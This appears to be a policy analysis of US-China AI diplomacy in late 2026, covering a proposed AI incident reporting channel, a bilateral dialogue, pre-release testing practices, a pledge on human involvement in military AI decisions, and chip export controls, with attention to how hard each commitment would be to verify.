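On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Five days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their statements are otherwise almost identical. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspections or limits on computing.

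The planned US-China incident channel is a system of national reporting without a quota. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He gives the example of an AI system that breaks into websites in the other country. The victim might discover such an incident without a report, which would give each side a partial check on the other's reporting. Neither would have a similar check on an accident inside a laboratory in the other country.

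In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help their experts agree on what to measure, but it would not let either side check the other's models.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This promise would be even harder to verify than a ban on training runs, because commanders make such decisions in secret. On the same trip, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control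 or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

The United States had also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence, as it tried to build up its own production. If that continues, American and Taiwanese sales records will cover less of China's chip stock.

American policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the government to prepare anyway by speeding up work on verification technology, although they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
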